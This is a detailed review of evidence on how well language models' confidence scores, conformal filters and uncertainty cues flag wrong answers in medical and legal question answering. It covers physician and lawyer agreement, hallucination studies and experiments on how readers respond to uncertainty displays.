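A model answering a multiple-choice question can see which answers are possible. In a later study, *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) used questions from the US medical licensing exam, both with and without the options. GPT-5-mini rewrote the questions, grouped the sampled answers by meaning and compared them with the exam's correct option. An intensive-care doctor checked a sample of its marking and agreed 89% of the time.

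The table compares the two formats. Confidence is 100% when all ten sampled answers agree and falls as they spread out.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with options | 58% | 73% | 89% |
| Accuracy without options | 37% | 50% | 69% |
| Confidence with options | 60% | 83% | 93% |
| Confidence without options | 71% | 88% | 90% |
| Brier score with options | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
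| Brier score without options | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Accuracy fell by 20 to 23 points, but confidence fell by only about three points for GPT-5.1 and rose for the other two models. A forecaster who ignored the answers and always stated GPT-5.1's accuracy would have a Brier score of about 0.10 with the options and 0.21 without them. GPT-5.1's confidence scores beat this forecaster on the multiple-choice version (0.07) but not on the open one (0.24). The same is true of the other two models. (The comparison is approximate, since the accuracy figures come from one answer per question and the Brier scores from the majority of ten.)

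This is some of the most direct evidence on whether results from questions with fixed answers hold for open ones, and it is discouraging about calibration. The gap may be exaggerated, partly because ten open answers can form up to ten groups instead of four, so the two confidence scales may not be equivalent. Removing the options can also turn a question with one right answer into one with several, and good answers that the exam did not list may then be marked wrong. The paper reports no AUROC for the open format, so the scores may still rank open answers reasonably well. With the options, AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.90 for the nine models in the full study and 0.80 for GPT-5.1.

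The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether irrelevant facts about a patient affect accuracy and confidence. They added one sentence to each case giving the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. On the open questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the patient was described as homosexual and by 0.6 points when the patient was described as heterosexual. In one case of kidney failure caused by liver disease, GPT-5.1 switched to a diagnosis of kidney disease caused by HIV, although nothing in the case supported it, and its confidence stayed high.

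The same sentence also made calibration worse. With the answer options included, it raised the Brier score of OpenBioLLM-70B, a model adapted to medicine, by 32%. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points, but its confidence fell by only 0.1. A hospital that referred uncertain answers to a doctor could therefore miss more errors for some patients than for others, even if the system looked well calibrated on average.

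### Reference texts as the truth

Unlike an exam answer, which has one main point, advice has many. Cherian and colleagues tested their conformal filters on MedLFQA, a collection of about 4,850 health questions, each with a reference answer written by a person or a language model. They describe only 201 of these answers as gold-standard physician responses.

GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the reference answer supported each claim, and these judgments served as the ground truth. The guarantee therefore means that, 90% of the time, GPT-3.5 would find support in the reference for everything left in the answer. A correct kidney warning about metformin would count as an error if the reference omitted it. GPT-3.5 could also accept false claims, since a model may tend to accept claims it wrote.

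The filter kept an average of 24% of the claims with a 90% guarantee and a score based on how often a claim appeared in other sampled answers. The researchers then combined four scores, including this one and the model's assessments of its own claims, and chose the weights that kept the most text while preserving the guarantee within groups of questions. This raised the average to 39%, or about eight claims instead of five in a 20-claim answer.

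When the target was instead to keep at least 70% of each answer, the stated chance that everything left was supported fell to between 50% and 85%. These percentages were well calibrated against GPT-3.5's labels. The experiment used more than 2,300 labelled answers just to set the cut-offs. A language model can label that many quickly, but it would take a clinic's doctors a long time.

The claim scores tracked the truth better here than on biographies, but the two experiments defined truth differently, so this does not show that medicine is easier. A Wikipedia article on a well-known person covers far more facts than a short answer about a vaccine, and GPT-3.5 may have given much the same short answer itself.

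### Checking against guidelines and patient records

A clinical guideline is a better standard than another model's answer, but it is difficult to apply. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that splits answers into claims, checks each claim against passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines and corrects the answer if needed. The system verifies answers rather than estimating confidence in them, but a system like it could supply the labels for testing a confidence score.

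After correction, only 32 final answers (1.7%) still contained a genuine error, and experts judged 95% of the accepted claims to be clinically correct. However, only 45% to 51% of the claims the program rejected were wrong. Two verifiers also agreed only moderately, at 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A verifier is given five short passages and must decide whether they apply to this kind of patient, whether the units match and whether an apparent contradiction is real.

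False rejections matter more for testing confidence scores than for correcting answers. Suppose a confidence score ranks every true claim above every false one, and a verifier rejects all the false claims along with an equal number of true ones, whose scores are average for true claims. Half of the claims labelled false would then be true, and the score's measured AUROC would be 0.75 instead of its real value of 1.0.

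A check against the patient's own record is the closest match to the blood test in the doctor's reply. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) used discharge summaries, which tell patients what happened in hospital and what to do next. Doctors wrote 100 of them and language models wrote another 100. Two trained medical experts compared each summary with the longer hospital note it was based on and marked every passage the note did not support.

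The researchers ran each summary through a language model twice, with and without the hospital note, and recorded how the note changed the probability of every word or piece of a word. If the note raises the probability of "metoprolol" from 2% to 30%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 2.7, which suggests that the note supports the word. If the probability stays at 2%, the logarithm is zero. A classifier trained on the experts' markings combined hundreds of these measurements. The researchers call this uncertainty estimation, but the method is partly verification because the model reads the note.

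The table gives the results for two medical models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged words that the experts marked, averaged over all cut-offs. Random flagging would score about the share of all words that the experts marked.

| | Doctors' summaries | Models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Words marked unsupported | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| Semantic entropy, AUROC | 0.58–0.64 | 0.54–0.55 |
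| Trained classifier, AUROC | 0.88–0.89 | 0.88–0.94 |
| Semantic entropy, average precision | 0.09 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Trained classifier, average precision | 0.50–0.55 | 0.23–0.29 |

The classifier's AUROC was high, at 0.94, but its average precision on the models' summaries was only 0.29 because so few words were wrong. A nurse checking words flagged with that level of precision would find that about seven in ten were fine.

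The poor result for semantic entropy is weak evidence against it. The summaries already existed, so Xiao and colleagues could not sample new answers. Instead, they had a model explain each sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations varied. A model could easily explain an invented instruction the same way every time.

Doctors' summaries contained an average of 2.9 unsupported passages each, compared with 1.1 in the models' summaries. This does not necessarily mean that doctors make more mistakes. Two people can check whether a note supports a passage, but an unsupported passage may still be true. In one example, the experts marked an instruction to keep taking metoprolol and simvastatin at the usual dose, but the doctor may well have known about these drugs from another part of the record.

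The classifier was tested on only about 20 summaries of each kind, all from one Boston hospital, and it did worse with models of 70 billion parameters. The researchers have not tried it on radiology reports, though they cite a sampling method that scores such reports sentence by sentence.

### How often physicians agree

HealthBench does not test confidence scores, but its free-text replies are closer to real advice. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench data containing 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In the study of diagnosis and treatment answers described above, two physicians agreed on 93% of marks. Comparing a short answer with a reference is evidently much easier than judging advice.

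The disagreement limits how well any confidence score can do. If a share *q* of physicians would say that a reply meets a criterion, the chance that two physicians chosen at random disagree is

$$2q(1-q)$$

The best possible forecast of one physician's verdict is *q*, and its expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*), exactly half the disagreement rate. With disagreement of about 22%, even a perfect forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.11 against one physician's marks. The physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, so a system that always stated 77% would score 0.18. Knowing *q* exactly for every answer would therefore reduce the Brier score by only slightly more than a third.

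A larger panel would help, because the target for a confidence score could then be the share of physicians who accept a reply. But 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, which is too few to estimate that share. Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would not help much. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and discarding the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

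Ideally, a system would warn readers when experts are likely to disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length and wording of the text and got an AUROC of 0.58. Numerical summaries of the text's meaning did no better than guessing, at 0.485. They did not try semantic entropy or any other confidence score, which might do better. They cite an AUROC of 0.78 for predicting expert disagreement in a study of eye scans, which suggests that structured tasks are easier.

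Physicians also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and, in cases of atypia, agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time. If the score for the biopsy in the doctor's reply is a forecast of what the same pathologist would say next time, 80% would be far too high for a typical case of atypia. Confidence could still be higher for clear cases and lower for borderline ones.

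Language models increasingly grade answers in place of physicians. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 47 questions about women's health. Four to six clinicians wrote reference answers to each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers on 23 criteria, and GPT-5.4 graded them again as a check.

The two AI judges gave the same verdict (correct, partly correct or incorrect) on only 51.6% of replies, which is 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet they ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Each model's average came from about 141 replies, so many of the marking errors would have cancelled out. A confidence score has to be right about individual replies, so it cannot be tested against labels this inconsistent.

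The judges agreed on 72.8% of marks for how a reply handled uncertainty, only slightly more than chance would produce. Physicians agreed more often on a similar task in HealthBench, where they disagreed on 19% of the criteria about hedging, a smaller share than for any other topic.

*WHBench* tests recent models but not their confidence scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 72.1%, and 35.5% of its replies were fully correct. The primary judge found an unsafe statement or an unsafe omission in 13% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies and 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. The judge and the top two models come from the same company, but GPT-5.4 ranked the models similarly, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the order.

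Missing information was the main risk in 14 of the 47 questions, and even the best model gave adequate advice on follow-up and alternatives only 65% of the time. Each claim in a reply that leaves out such information could still be true and deserve high confidence.

### A change of hospital

A score that works in one hospital may fail in another. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example involving chronic kidney disease, using five ordinary classifiers rather than language models. Eniolade trained the classifiers on tables of blood tests and other measurements from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease, and then applied them to 97 patients from Boston, 23.7% of whom had it.

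The classifiers ranked the test patients from Vellore perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. In Boston the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. Eniolade also used conformal prediction to give each patient a set of possible labels ("disease", "no disease", both or neither), aiming to include the right label 90% of the time. The sets included the right label 80% to 98% of the time in Vellore and 21% to 25% of the time in Boston.

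A logistic regression classifier gave every Boston patient exactly one label, which was correct for 23.7% of them. The same share had the disease, so the classifier probably labelled everyone as ill. The label sets did not reveal this problem, because a single label per patient suggests confidence. Another classifier gave some warning by returning an empty set for about half of the Boston patients, which can happen when none of the possible labels fits the past cases well enough.

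Eniolade calls this a stress test rather than a validation. It was a harsh test because seven of the 24 measurements were missing in Boston, so the study filled them in with typical values from Vellore. The definition of the disease also changed, from the diagnosis supplied with the Indian data to a formula based on blood tests during one hospital stay in Boston. The fall in coverage therefore doesn't indicate how a typical change of hospital would affect a language model's confidence scores.

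The causes could still arise with language models. A hospital may treat different patients, leave different gaps in its records or use different diagnostic criteria, and any of these can break exchangeability. Checking just 97 cases would make a fall in coverage to 25% obvious, with a margin of error of about nine points. A hospital would need to check about 200 of its own cases to measure coverage of about 85% to within five points and so distinguish it from the promised 90%.

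## Evidence from legal questions

A court database can show whether a case exists, which court decided it and, usually, what the court held, but not who should win a close case or whether a worn sofa shows normal wear and tear. Researchers have tested language models on both kinds of question but have rarely checked whether readers could use a confidence score to spot a wrong answer.

### Facts about cases

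*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known calibration test in law, but it is now mostly of historical interest because its models are so old. The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 up to fourteen questions about each case, such as who wrote the opinion and whether the court upheld the lower court's decision. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

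Expected calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but only the third best calibrated. All four models were overconfident. Calibration was worse on harder questions and for lower courts, and when asked to name a judge or court, the models named famous ones too often.

Five of the fourteen questions had no answer key. One asked for a case's central holding, the principle that later courts take from it. Here Dahl and colleagues sampled two answers and had GPT-4 judge whether they contradicted each other. They report that the models hallucinated on at least 63% of questions about central holdings. But a contradiction shows only that at least one of the two answers is false, so the share of single answers that are false could be lower than 63%. If 63% of independent pairs contradict each other, both answers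 are right in at most 37% of pairs, so at least 39% of single answers are false (1 − √0.37).

The researchers deliberately did not treat agreement between a model's answers as a sign of truth, because a model that repeats the same mistake gives consistent answers. For example, when they asked GPT-4 what happened to a case after the Supreme Court's decision, it tended to say that the litigation ended there, although many such cases go back to a lower court.

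Sampling also gives little protection when the question contains an error, because every sample is an answer to the same mistaken question and the answers may well agree. When asked what year a case was overruled, most of the models readily gave a year even when no court had ever overruled the case.

### Research tools and a comparison with lawyers

Lawyers more often use tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial tools of this kind on 202 preregistered questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete.

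| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

Westlaw's higher hallucination rate comes partly from its longer answers. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate from 17% to about 26%, closing more than half of the gap between the two tools.

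Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, for the opposite of what the Court had held. It also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect the software suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law but left the text in place. If so, a lawyer who checked only the cited claims would miss some of those most likely to be false.

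Newer products have done much better. *VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT and three legal research tools with practising lawyers on 200 questions written by law firms. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

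These scores are shares of the available points. An answer with minor errors still earned two of the three points for accuracy, so ChatGPT's accuracy score of 80% does not mean that four in five answers were right. The lawyers also lost points for brevity, because their short answers often left out parts of the reference answer. They received fewer zeros than the AI products. The comparison still shows how capable the tools were by July 2025, when Vals AI collected the answers, but it does not test confidence. Each product received every question at least three times, so Vals AI could have checked whether a product was more accurate when its repeated answers agreed, but the report does not make this comparison.

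### Who should win a close case

The most informative experiment on contested questions is in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025). It used 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals, the level below the Supreme Court, in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model reduced each decision to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, changed the names, and avoided hinting at the outcome. Three other models then had to reason step by step and say which party should win.

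Each model received each question 20 times in exactly the same words. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which should make the answers as repeatable as possible. They called a model unstable on a question if it chose one party in some answers and the other in the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
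| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

o1, tested on 50 of the questions, was unstable on 14 (28%), but its temperature was fixed at 1, which encourages variation. Even 20 calls can miss rarer changes in the answer.

A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, though the paper doesn't report how many pairs the expert read. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. In a case about commercial speech, for example, the law required that a restriction be no broader than necessary. All three models produced some answers concluding that the restriction met this test and others concluding that it failed.

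Instability on these questions is therefore not a sign of error, since two sound opinions can reach opposite results, as the judges' own opinions did. It also does not seem to show that a case is close, because the models should then have been unstable on the same cases. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. So if a model sides with the tenant in 14 answers out of 20, this is better evidence about that model than about the tenant's chances.

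Stability is also an unreliable sign that an answer is right. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions. The published totals imply that between 48% and 59% of these answers matched the court's decision, depending on the results for the other 53 questions. If this consistency were read as 100% confidence that the answers match the court's decisions, that confidence would be too high by at least 41 percentage points.

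Checking whether a second model agreed did not help either. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 chose the same party in 79.25% of cases. In the other 20.75%, exactly one of them matched the court. Since their rates of matching the court add up to 106.8%, both matched it in 43.0% of all cases, or only 54% of the cases in which they agreed. GPT-4o alone matched the court just as often. The models may agree because their training was similar, or because the summaries leaned towards one side despite o1's instructions.

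None of the three models' rates in the last column clearly differs from chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that two models did slightly better than chance, based on a margin of error of about one point. That margin treats all 10,000 calls to each model as independent, but the 20 calls about each case give nearly the same result. With 500 independent cases, the margin is about four points.

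Every case in this test was difficult, so the experiment can't rule out that stability works well as a confidence score over a normal mixture of cases. Models might be stable and right on easy cases and unstable on hard ones. The models tested are also about two years old, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. The questions and code are public, so the test is easy to repeat.

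### How ordinary people read a clause

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it, and some have started asking chatbots. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the meaning of "landscaping" in the trampoline case. The paper points out that using a chatbot this way assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it.

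For legal questions, researchers can at least measure what the model is supposed to predict. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether insurance covered the loss in each of 138 invented disputes. An earlier study had collected opinions on these disputes from more than 1,300 people, about 30 per dispute. Fourteen of the models were open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4.

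GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. Its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered". With the best possible cut-off, they predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Only one other model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to follow instructions, explained more than half of the variation.

GPT-4's probabilities were much too extreme as forecasts of opinion. Based on a line fitted to the results, roughly 80% of people thought a loss was covered when GPT-4 was certain that it was, and roughly 30% still thought so when GPT-4 was certain that it was not. Sometimes GPT-4 was confident in an answer that most people rejected. In one dispute, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged the walls. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4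 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

Purushothama and colleagues also worded each question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the model disagreed with a statement. All nine wordings got the same answer in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4's answers were unanimous on 5 of the 138 disputes. Some wordings contain double negatives that would confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time.

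This is a serious problem for sampling methods, which normally repeat one wording. A model could give the same reading of a clause 20 times and reverse it when the user rephrases the question, so a landlord and a tenant could each get a confident answer in their own favour. Any confidence score for the meaning of a clause should draw on several wordings of the question, although this experiment does not show that averaging over them would produce a good forecast.

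### How lawyers grade open answers

Researchers now usually grade open legal answers against a checklist. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 649 Chinese legal questions. Of these, 473 are consultations, mainly from real users, and the rest are written in the style of a bar exam. Lawyers and doctoral students who had passed the national legal exam wrote 12,337 criteria, an average of 19 per question. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model checks whether the answer meets it.

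In one example, three creditors have a claim on the same car. The answer earned 26 points for putting them in the right order and explaining why, but it missed points because it didn't cite the relevant articles of the civil code or warn that the order depends on the registration records. Confidence scores for the individual claims in the answer would not reflect either omission. Such scores are therefore hard to test against a checklist grade, since a low grade may reflect missing advice rather than false claims. Someone would still have to mark each claim separately.

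Kimi K2.6 did best of the 18 models, with 75% of the available points. It scored 82% on exam-style questions but 73% on consultations. Most of the other strong models showed a similar gap, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better on consultations than on exam-style questions. The criteria penalise overconfident advice. Two similar schemes exist, PRBench-Law with 500 questions in English and PLawBench with 850 in Chinese. PLawBench often puts several requirements into one criterion, which makes the criterion harder to apply.

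Chen and colleagues had three legal experts grade six models' answers to 50 questions. A model judge put pairs of models in the same order as the experts 90% of the time. The 90% figure comes from comparing average scores, so it does not show how often the experts agreed with one another about a particular answer.

Lawyers can agree fairly well on whether a research answer is accurate. In Magesh and colleagues' study, a fourth evaluator independently marked 48 answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated and matched the original marks 85% of the time, or 0.77 after allowing for chance. Agreeing on the quality of an argument is harder. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners graded the same 15 essay answers to three questions, using the official grading rules and the same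 model answers. Their agreement was only 0.36 on a similar scale.

Nearly all the disagreement between examiners came from one question, where agreement was −0.34, worse than chance, compared with 0.75 on the other two. Three candidates had reached the right conclusion on that question without citing the section of the code that decided the matter, and the grading rules did not specify how serious this omission was. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. The pass mark was about half, so the same answer could pass or fail depending on the examiner.

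Akarajaradwong and colleagues then had 26 language models grade the same answers. On the contested answers, 22 models gave scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, three fell between the lenient and strict examiners, and one came close to the strict examiner but did not match those marks consistently. Agreement among the three models that the researchers studied most closely was 0.77, about twice that among the lawyers.

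The study is small, but it shows how model-written labels could hide disagreement among examiners. If a confidence score gives one of these contested answers a 95% chance of being acceptable, labels from a panel of models will make the score look well calibrated, even though one examiner in three would fail the answer. As with the physicians in HealthBench, the remedy is to collect several experts' marks for each answer and keep them separate.

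### A direct test of conformal prediction

Direct tests of confidence methods in law are very scarce. Published tests of semantic entropy or claim scoring on legal advice are hard to find, and the nearest thing to a conformal test concerns court decisions rather than advice. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, used 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict from the facts of each case whether the Court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights.

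On a sample of 200 cases, half of them with a violation, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.85, Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.83, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies had 0.84. The two language models were moderately calibrated, with ECEs of 0.21 and 0.16. Saka also tried combining the models' scores for each paragraph of facts with several formulas for weighing evidence. This raised ECE to about 0.46, which Saka attributes mainly to a formula that assumed a violation in 90% of cases, the rate in the training data, instead of the sample's 50%.

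Conformal prediction then gave each case a set containing "violation", "no violation" or both. Even with the badly calibrated combined scores, the sets included the right outcome 91% to 92% of the time, against a target of 90%, in line with the method's proven guarantee. But a set containing both outcomes is always right, and a person must then review the case.

The best version of the system was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided without review, and only 0.5% of all cases were both decided this way and wrong. It must therefore have decided only about 16% of cases itself and sent the rest to a lawyer. On the same 1,000 cases, always predicting a violation would have been right 89.8% of the time, but wrong in every case the applicant lost. The language models scored only the smaller sample, so the figures for 1,000 cases presumably come from the word-frequency classifier.

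Saka mentions an earlier study of when a system should decline to predict a legal outcome. Saka's own task is very different from answering the tenant's question, because the outcome is a recorded yes or no, the facts come from published judgments, and nobody had to decide which of several pieces of advice was acceptable. The result supports using conformal prediction to decide which cases a lawyer should review, if the new cases resemble the old ones.

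### Jurisdiction and date

New legal questions often differ from the old ones, and exchangeability is less plausible because a legal statement can be true in one place and false in another. For example, "The landlord has 21 days" is correct for a tenant in California but wrong in a state with a different deadline. Setting a separate cut-off for each of the 50 states at a 10% error rate requires at least 450 checked answers, which would cover only one topic.

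Models' accuracy also varies by court. Dahl and colleagues found the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on cases from district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin. Among regional appeal courts, the models did best on the one that covers California and its neighbours. They did worst on the one in Washington, D.C., which surprised the researchers because lawyers consider it especially influential. A confidence cut-off chosen using cases from well-known courts would probably let through too many false claims about local ones. In Vals AI's newer test, scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT's scores did not drop.

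The date matters just as much, because one ruling can make many old labels wrong on the same day. In 2022 the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, which had set the "undue burden" test for abortion laws. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI later gave the old test as current law and linked it to a real case that no court had overruled. A lawyer who marked the same answer true before 2022 would have been right. Sampling might not reveal the problem, because a model may have been trained on far more text about the old rule than the new one and so repeat the old one every time.

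Even a carefully written answer key can go out of date within months. One of Vals AI's questions asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, from March 2025, was three. Colorado's requirement ended on 1 July, and the products answered during the first three weeks of July. ChatGPT found two states with laws in force, which was correct by then.

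Precedent is a deeper problem for exchangeability, which requires that the order of the cases doesn't matter. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme point out that in a common-law system like that of the United States, a decision for one party makes later courts more likely to favour parties in a similar position. Cases decided before an important ruling therefore aren't exchangeable with cases decided after it. Weighting past questions by their similarity to new ones doesn't solve this, just as it didn't solve the problem of a changed deposit deadline.

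A tenants' advice service could record the place and date of every label and discard the labels that a new law or ruling affects. It would then have no guarantee for answers about the new rule until lawyers had checked enough of them.

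## Evidence from readers and from systems in use

A tenant might still send the landlord the wrong letter even if the cut-off is well chosen and every doubtful claim is marked. A confidence signal is useful only if it leads people to catch wrong answers without making them reject too many right ones. AUROC can't measure this because its calculation doesn't include how readers respond to the signal.

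### Flags on 1,000 answers

Suppose a clinic's model gives 1,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and a flag marks 80% of the wrong answers but also 20% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Fewer than a third of the 260 flags mark an error, so the flags help only if somebody checks the flagged answers. If doctors check every flagged answer and always find the truth, the number of errors falls from 100 to 20, with about a quarter of the work of checking everything. If they simply reject every flagged answer, they make the right decision 800 times (720 acceptances and 80 rejections), compared with 900 times if they ignore the flags and accept everything.

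Most scores for long answers would do worse than this. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a flag this good needs an AUROC of about 0.88. At 0.77, roughly the best that Bouchard and colleagues measured on biographies, catching 80% of the errors would also mean flagging about 42% of the right answers, for a total of more than 450 flagged answers, right and wrong.

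*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how people cope with too many marks. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 checked long answers before passing them to a teammate, and could make only five checks per answer. When every sentence had a label for low, medium or high support, only about half of the items they inspected contained an error. With the researchers' own system, which ranks specific doubtful details and explains how each might be wrong, 92% of inspected items did. Participants also finished sooner with that system (22 minutes against 29), but their verdicts were not significantly more accurate. Nobody worked without cues, so the study can't show whether sentence labels are better than no cues.

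Six of the 18 worried that the system's suggestions fragmented their reading or drew their attention away from unmarked text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring short passages within an answer, similarly warns that readers may assume someone has checked all the unhighlighted text. Errors that the model repeats would be among the 20 that pass unflagged.

### Experiments that counted right decisions

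Three experiments measured whether people judged more accurately when they saw a cue beside a model's answer.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports on 404 online workers in the United States who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some saw real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For two groups, the researchers added an expression of doubt to half the answers, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "There is uncertainty, but".

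Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave similar questions to 192 graduates without medical jobs. Again, half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

For *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) had 148 employees of their company read AI-written biographies in which 43% of the claims were false. The employees then judged whether a statement about the subject of the biography was correct.

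| Experiment | Cue | Right without cue | Right with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I’m Not Sure, But…* | First-person doubt | 64% | 73% |
| | Impersonal doubt | 64% | 68% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Score for whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| | Score for each step | 66% | 65% |
| | Shading on words | 66% | 65% |
| Do and Geyer | False claims highlighted | 78% | 66% |
| | True claims highlighted | 78% | 78% |
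| | False claims removed | 78% | 86% |
| | False claims made vague | 78% | 90% |

Only first-person doubt made a significant difference compared with no expressed doubt. Even then, participants did no better than a fourth group that had no AI. That group got 74% right and took less time than people who saw the AI's answers without expressed doubt.

The researchers had also added the expressions of doubt at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked as a general reminder to be careful. People in the first-person group searched the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others, yet they were about equally accurate on both. Almost any reason for doubt will help when half of the answers are wrong, but in the clinic example, where 90% are right, the same reminder might mostly waste time.

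None of Villavicencio and colleagues' uncertainty displays made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Participants agreed with 52% of the wrong answers without a display and 52% to 57% with one. Shading on words significantly increased agreement overall, from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step reduced link clicks by about 43% and web searches by about 28%, perhaps because readers felt able to judge the answer from the display alone. The experiment used ordinary scores, which are often overconfident, so better scores might still help.

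The result of Do and Geyer's experiment is harder to blame on wrong labels, because their labels came from human fact-checkers. Someone who trusted the highlights completely would have been right nearly every time, but people who saw the false claims highlighted were right only 66% of the time. Their accuracy was not significantly worse than that of people who saw no highlights, but it was significantly worse than that of people who saw text with the false claims removed or made vague.

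Removing false claims works well when the labels are perfect. Filtering by a real confidence score would also remove true claims, such as the kidney warning in the metformin reply. Participants didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, even though a mark showed where text had been cut, so a patient might not realise that something important was missing.

A cue can also affect how sure readers are of their own decisions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, let people answer reasoning questions, see a model's answer and then revise their own. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, and adding the model's stated confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further. Readers' overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw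 the stated confidence. This could matter to a tenant deciding whether to sue, since someone who is too sure of winning may turn down a reasonable settlement.

### What readers think the model knows

Without an added signal, readers are poor judges of which answers to trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct after reading its explanation. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

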